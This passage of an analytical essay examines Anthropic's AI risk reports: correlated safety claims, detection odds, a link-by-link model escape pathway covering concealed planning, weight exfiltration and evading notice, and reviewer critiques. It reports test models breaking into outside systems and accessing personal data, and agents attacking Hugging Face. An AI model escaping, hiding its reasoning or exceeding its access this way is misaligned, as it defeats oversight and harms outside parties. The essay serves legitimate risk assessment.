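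Claim 1 isn't in the table because it concerns the evidence for the other claims. It is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. If that is right, the company can treat a lack of visible misbehaviour as a sign that there is little hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without Claim 1.

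Arguments, like safety measures, can share a common cause of failure, and an invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose Claim 1 has a 90% chance of being true. Claims 2, 3 and 4 each have a 95% chance of being true if Claim 1 is true, and a 30% chance if it is false. Each of the three is then wrong about 11.5% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about 0.15% of the time. Because they all depend on Claim 1, they are wrong together about 3.4% of the time, more than 20 times as often, and in nearly all of those cases Claim 1 is false.

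The emphasis has also shifted from individual pathways to general claims. In February, Anthropic spent about ten pages on the individual pathways. The August section on pathway-specific assessments takes up about two, although parts of Claim 5 also deal with particular kinds of threat. Mowshowitz finds that these assessments mostly follow from the general claims. A reader who doubts Claim 1 therefore has less separate analysis to rely on than in February, when each pathway had its own section.

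Claim 5 does contain a real chain of events for harms that people could still reverse. A misaligned model would probably need several attempts to do serious damage. Some of these would happen where Anthropic could see them, the company would notice at least one, and it would then act in time. If each attempt has an independent chance *d* of being noticed, the chance of noticing at least one of *n* attempts is:

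1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

With *d* at 10% and 20 attempts, this is 88%, so even weak detection looks reassuring. But if Anthropic always recognises the misbehaviour of a tenth of misaligned models and never recognises that of the rest, the chance of noticing a given model is 10%, however many attempts it makes. Mowshowitz also doubts that noticing dangerous misbehaviour would lead anyone to act, because it may look much like the minor misbehaviour that the company already sees and tolerates.

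### One pathway, link by link

The argument from repeated attempts doesn't work for an escape, because one success may be enough. The table below divides the escape pathway, the fifth on Anthropic's list, into a sequence of links. For each link, it gives the main kind of support and an observation that would undermine the conclusion that the risk is low.

| Link | What the estimate rests on | What would overturn it |
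|---|---|---|
| A model comes to pursue running outside Anthropic's control | Measurement of behaviour, plus a judgement that the tests would have revealed such an aim | A model preparing to copy itself during ordinary work |
| It plans the escape without giving itself away | Measurement, in tests of opaque reasoning and concealment | A model completing a long hidden task while its written reasoning looks innocent |
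| It gets its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, past the security controls | Mostly judgement about the controls | Testers getting a file of that size out of the company unnoticed |
| Anthropic doesn't notice in time | Measurement on test cases, and judgement about real ones | A serious unauthorised action that the company discovers only long afterwards |
| The copies survive and contribute to a catastrophe | Judgement | Copies of any model keeping themselves running for a month while people try to stop them |

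The support gets weaker further down the table. The strongest measurements are of the model's abilities in tests, and there are almost none of what happens after an escape. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's argument that the harm from an escape would probably be mitigated. He sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2 would do little harm, and he isn't convinced that the company could reliably stop future models from escaping.

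Even the first link is less secure than a long clean record suggests. A model that understood the consequences of getting caught would wait until it expected to succeed, and until then its record would look the same as that of a model with no wish to escape. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. Mowshowitz shares this concern and expects such sudden changes.

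For detection, Anthropic has AI models review much, but not all, of its agents' internal work, and people examine the most worrying cases. Anthropic has arguably already made an observation of the kind in the fourth row. During cybersecurity tests, models that were supposed to have no internet access broke into the systems of outside organisations. According to IBTimes UK, a testing partner's configuration error had left them connected, and the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. One model found a password, gained administrator rights and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic discovered the intrusions only when it reviewed old tests after the incidents at OpenAI.

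Anthropic's investigation found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The intrusions are therefore weak evidence about whether a model would want to escape, but they are evidence against another link in the causal chain, the assumption that the company would notice an escape in time. If the chance of missing a serious action rose from 10% to 50% (invented figures) and every other link stayed the same, the risk from this pathway would be five times as high.

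The August report's section on chemical and biological weapons contains a clearer case of one observation overturning a rating. In February, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known weapons of this kind as "very low but not negligible". Filters that block dangerous answers were among the main protections for its most capable model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the August edition disclosed eleven months of contractor exchanges without those filters, and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict. Finding the problem required checking whether the filters were running, which better tests of the filters wouldn't have shown.

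### What outside reviewers accepted

METR has reviewed at least part of each assessment. METR and an internal Anthropic team both accepted the pilot's rating but had doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2025) also considered Anthropic's redactions justified on balance. The separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 makes much the same argument as the February report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version to review and sent a revised text three weeks later (METR, 2026).

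METR was more critical of the February report's section on the risk that AI could automate research and speed it up dangerously. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests were too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. Colleagues who use the same models in the same office probably make similar mistakes. If the correlation between their answers were 0.5, the 16 answers would be about as informative as two independent ones, by the formula for repeated test scenarios.

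The outside review of August's misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

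Reviewers who accept a rating but doubt the argument for it must have other reasons for accepting it. They may think that current models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a reason that will weaken with each new model. Their agreement is useful evidence about the rating, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's chain of claims is sound.

Mowshowitz disputes several of the August claims. On Claim 6, he objects that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has found it, Anthropic must badly misunderstand its models, so its safeguards are unlikely to work as expected. This is the problem of estimating a late step as if the earlier failures hadn't happened. On Claim 7, he argues that a company which lists eight dangers and prepares for each has shown little about how it would handle a ninth. A fairer test would use dangers the company hadn't considered when it designed its defences.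 He is inclined to rate the risk "medium", though he still thinks near-term catastrophe is unlikely.

Anthropic also published a review by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, the review raised the concern that the company may have partly trained its models towards its own alignment tests, which would make good results less informative. A model can usefully criticize an argument's logic, but its approval would be poor evidence for Claim 1, because a model with strong covert capabilities could also approve the report.

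### Words or numbers

Nobody can check a rating of "low" against later events. Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions, which leaves the conclusion partly a matter of feel. Anthropic's own documents support his complaint. The summary of its June system card for Mythos 5 first gave the alignment risk as "low", and Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the text. Seven weeks later, the main news from the August report was a change from "very low" to "low".

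Vague words also hide how uncertain the product of several estimates is. Suppose "very unlikely to exist" means 1% to one reader and 5% to another, and the first takes "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that a quarter of the harm remains, while the second takes it to mean half. Their estimates of the risk from pervasive misalignment then differ by a factor of ten, though both could say that they agree with Anthropic.

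Verbal risk ratings can hide a contradiction. Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", so the total risk, which includes it, can't be "very low". Yet Anthropic writes that its arguments probably still support "very low" for the total, and that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. If the ratings had been numbers, somebody would probably have caught this before publication.

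The usual objection to publishing numbers is that they would be falsely precise. Anthropic says that the probabilities for automated research are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on a specific likelihood. A company that published a figure such as 0.3% might give readers more confidence than the evidence supports, as the summary of Rasmussen's reactor study did. Nobody could soon check the figure against outcomes either, because a forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 0.1% and one who puts it at 1% both see at least a 99% chance that no catastrophe happens this year.

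That reply is convincing for the final outcome and much less so for the failures before it. Anthropic could have published, at the start of 2026, its probability that one of its models would break into an outside organisation's systems within six months. A common way to score such a forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and lower scores are better:

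(0.02 − 1)² ≈ 0.96

(0.40 − 1)² = 0.36

A company that said 2% would have done much worse than one that said 40%. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, outsiders would have some idea how much to trust its judgement on questions nobody can score. For the final outcome, the broad bands that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend seem a reasonable compromise. If "very low" meant less than one in a thousand per year, readers would know what Anthropic was claiming without mistaking it for a measurement.

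### Safety cases for training, and the EU's requirement

So far, developers largely choose the topics and methods of these assessments themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers make safety cases for frontier training, which would require a safety argument before the model is finished and ready for release. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason to do this, because the agents carried it out during testing, which a safety case for release wouldn't have covered.

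Judging by that attack, a useful safety case for training would have to address at least three failures. Agents might reach systems outside the training or testing environment, tamper with the process that scores them, or leave behind material that helps later agents do the same. The safety case would also have to claim that staff would stop a run when the first warnings appeared. Each of these is an event that would happen at a specific time, so a developer could put it in a causal model and test the barriers before training began.

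Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) agree, under Measure 3.3, to model each *systemic risk* they have identified. Systemic risks are large-scale harms from the most capable models, including loss of control. Signatories must use methods that are at least state of the art, build on the risk scenarios they have already developed, and take account of the information they have gathered about the model and the risk. The Code is voluntary, and signing it can help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

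The Code describes the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. This definition doesn't specify whether a developer must draw a causal diagram, how many pathways to include, whether to treat their probabilities as independent, or how the result should be checked. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus among experts on what the state of the art is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that most AI-specific standards predate today's general-purpose systems, so existing standards offer limited help. The Code's next measure, on estimating risk, allows results in words as well as numbers. A developer could probably meet the requirement with either a Bayesian network or eight paragraphs of prose, and a regulator would have trouble showing that either was inadequate.

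### A checklist for reading a risk report

- What final outcome, period and set of models does the rating cover, and has any of these changed since the last report?
- Is the rating for the risk that this developer adds, or for the risk if every developer behaved the same way? Anthropic's February report promises both.
- Can you write each pathway as a sequence of events, with the barriers between them?
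- For each link, did somebody measure something, and were the conditions close to real use?
- Which claim would bring down several others if it were false?
- Did anyone check that the safeguards were running for every group of users and every system?
- Is the total at least as large as its largest part?
- Did the developer say in advance what observation would make it raise the rating?
- What could the outside reviewers see, and could the developer have stopped them from publishing?
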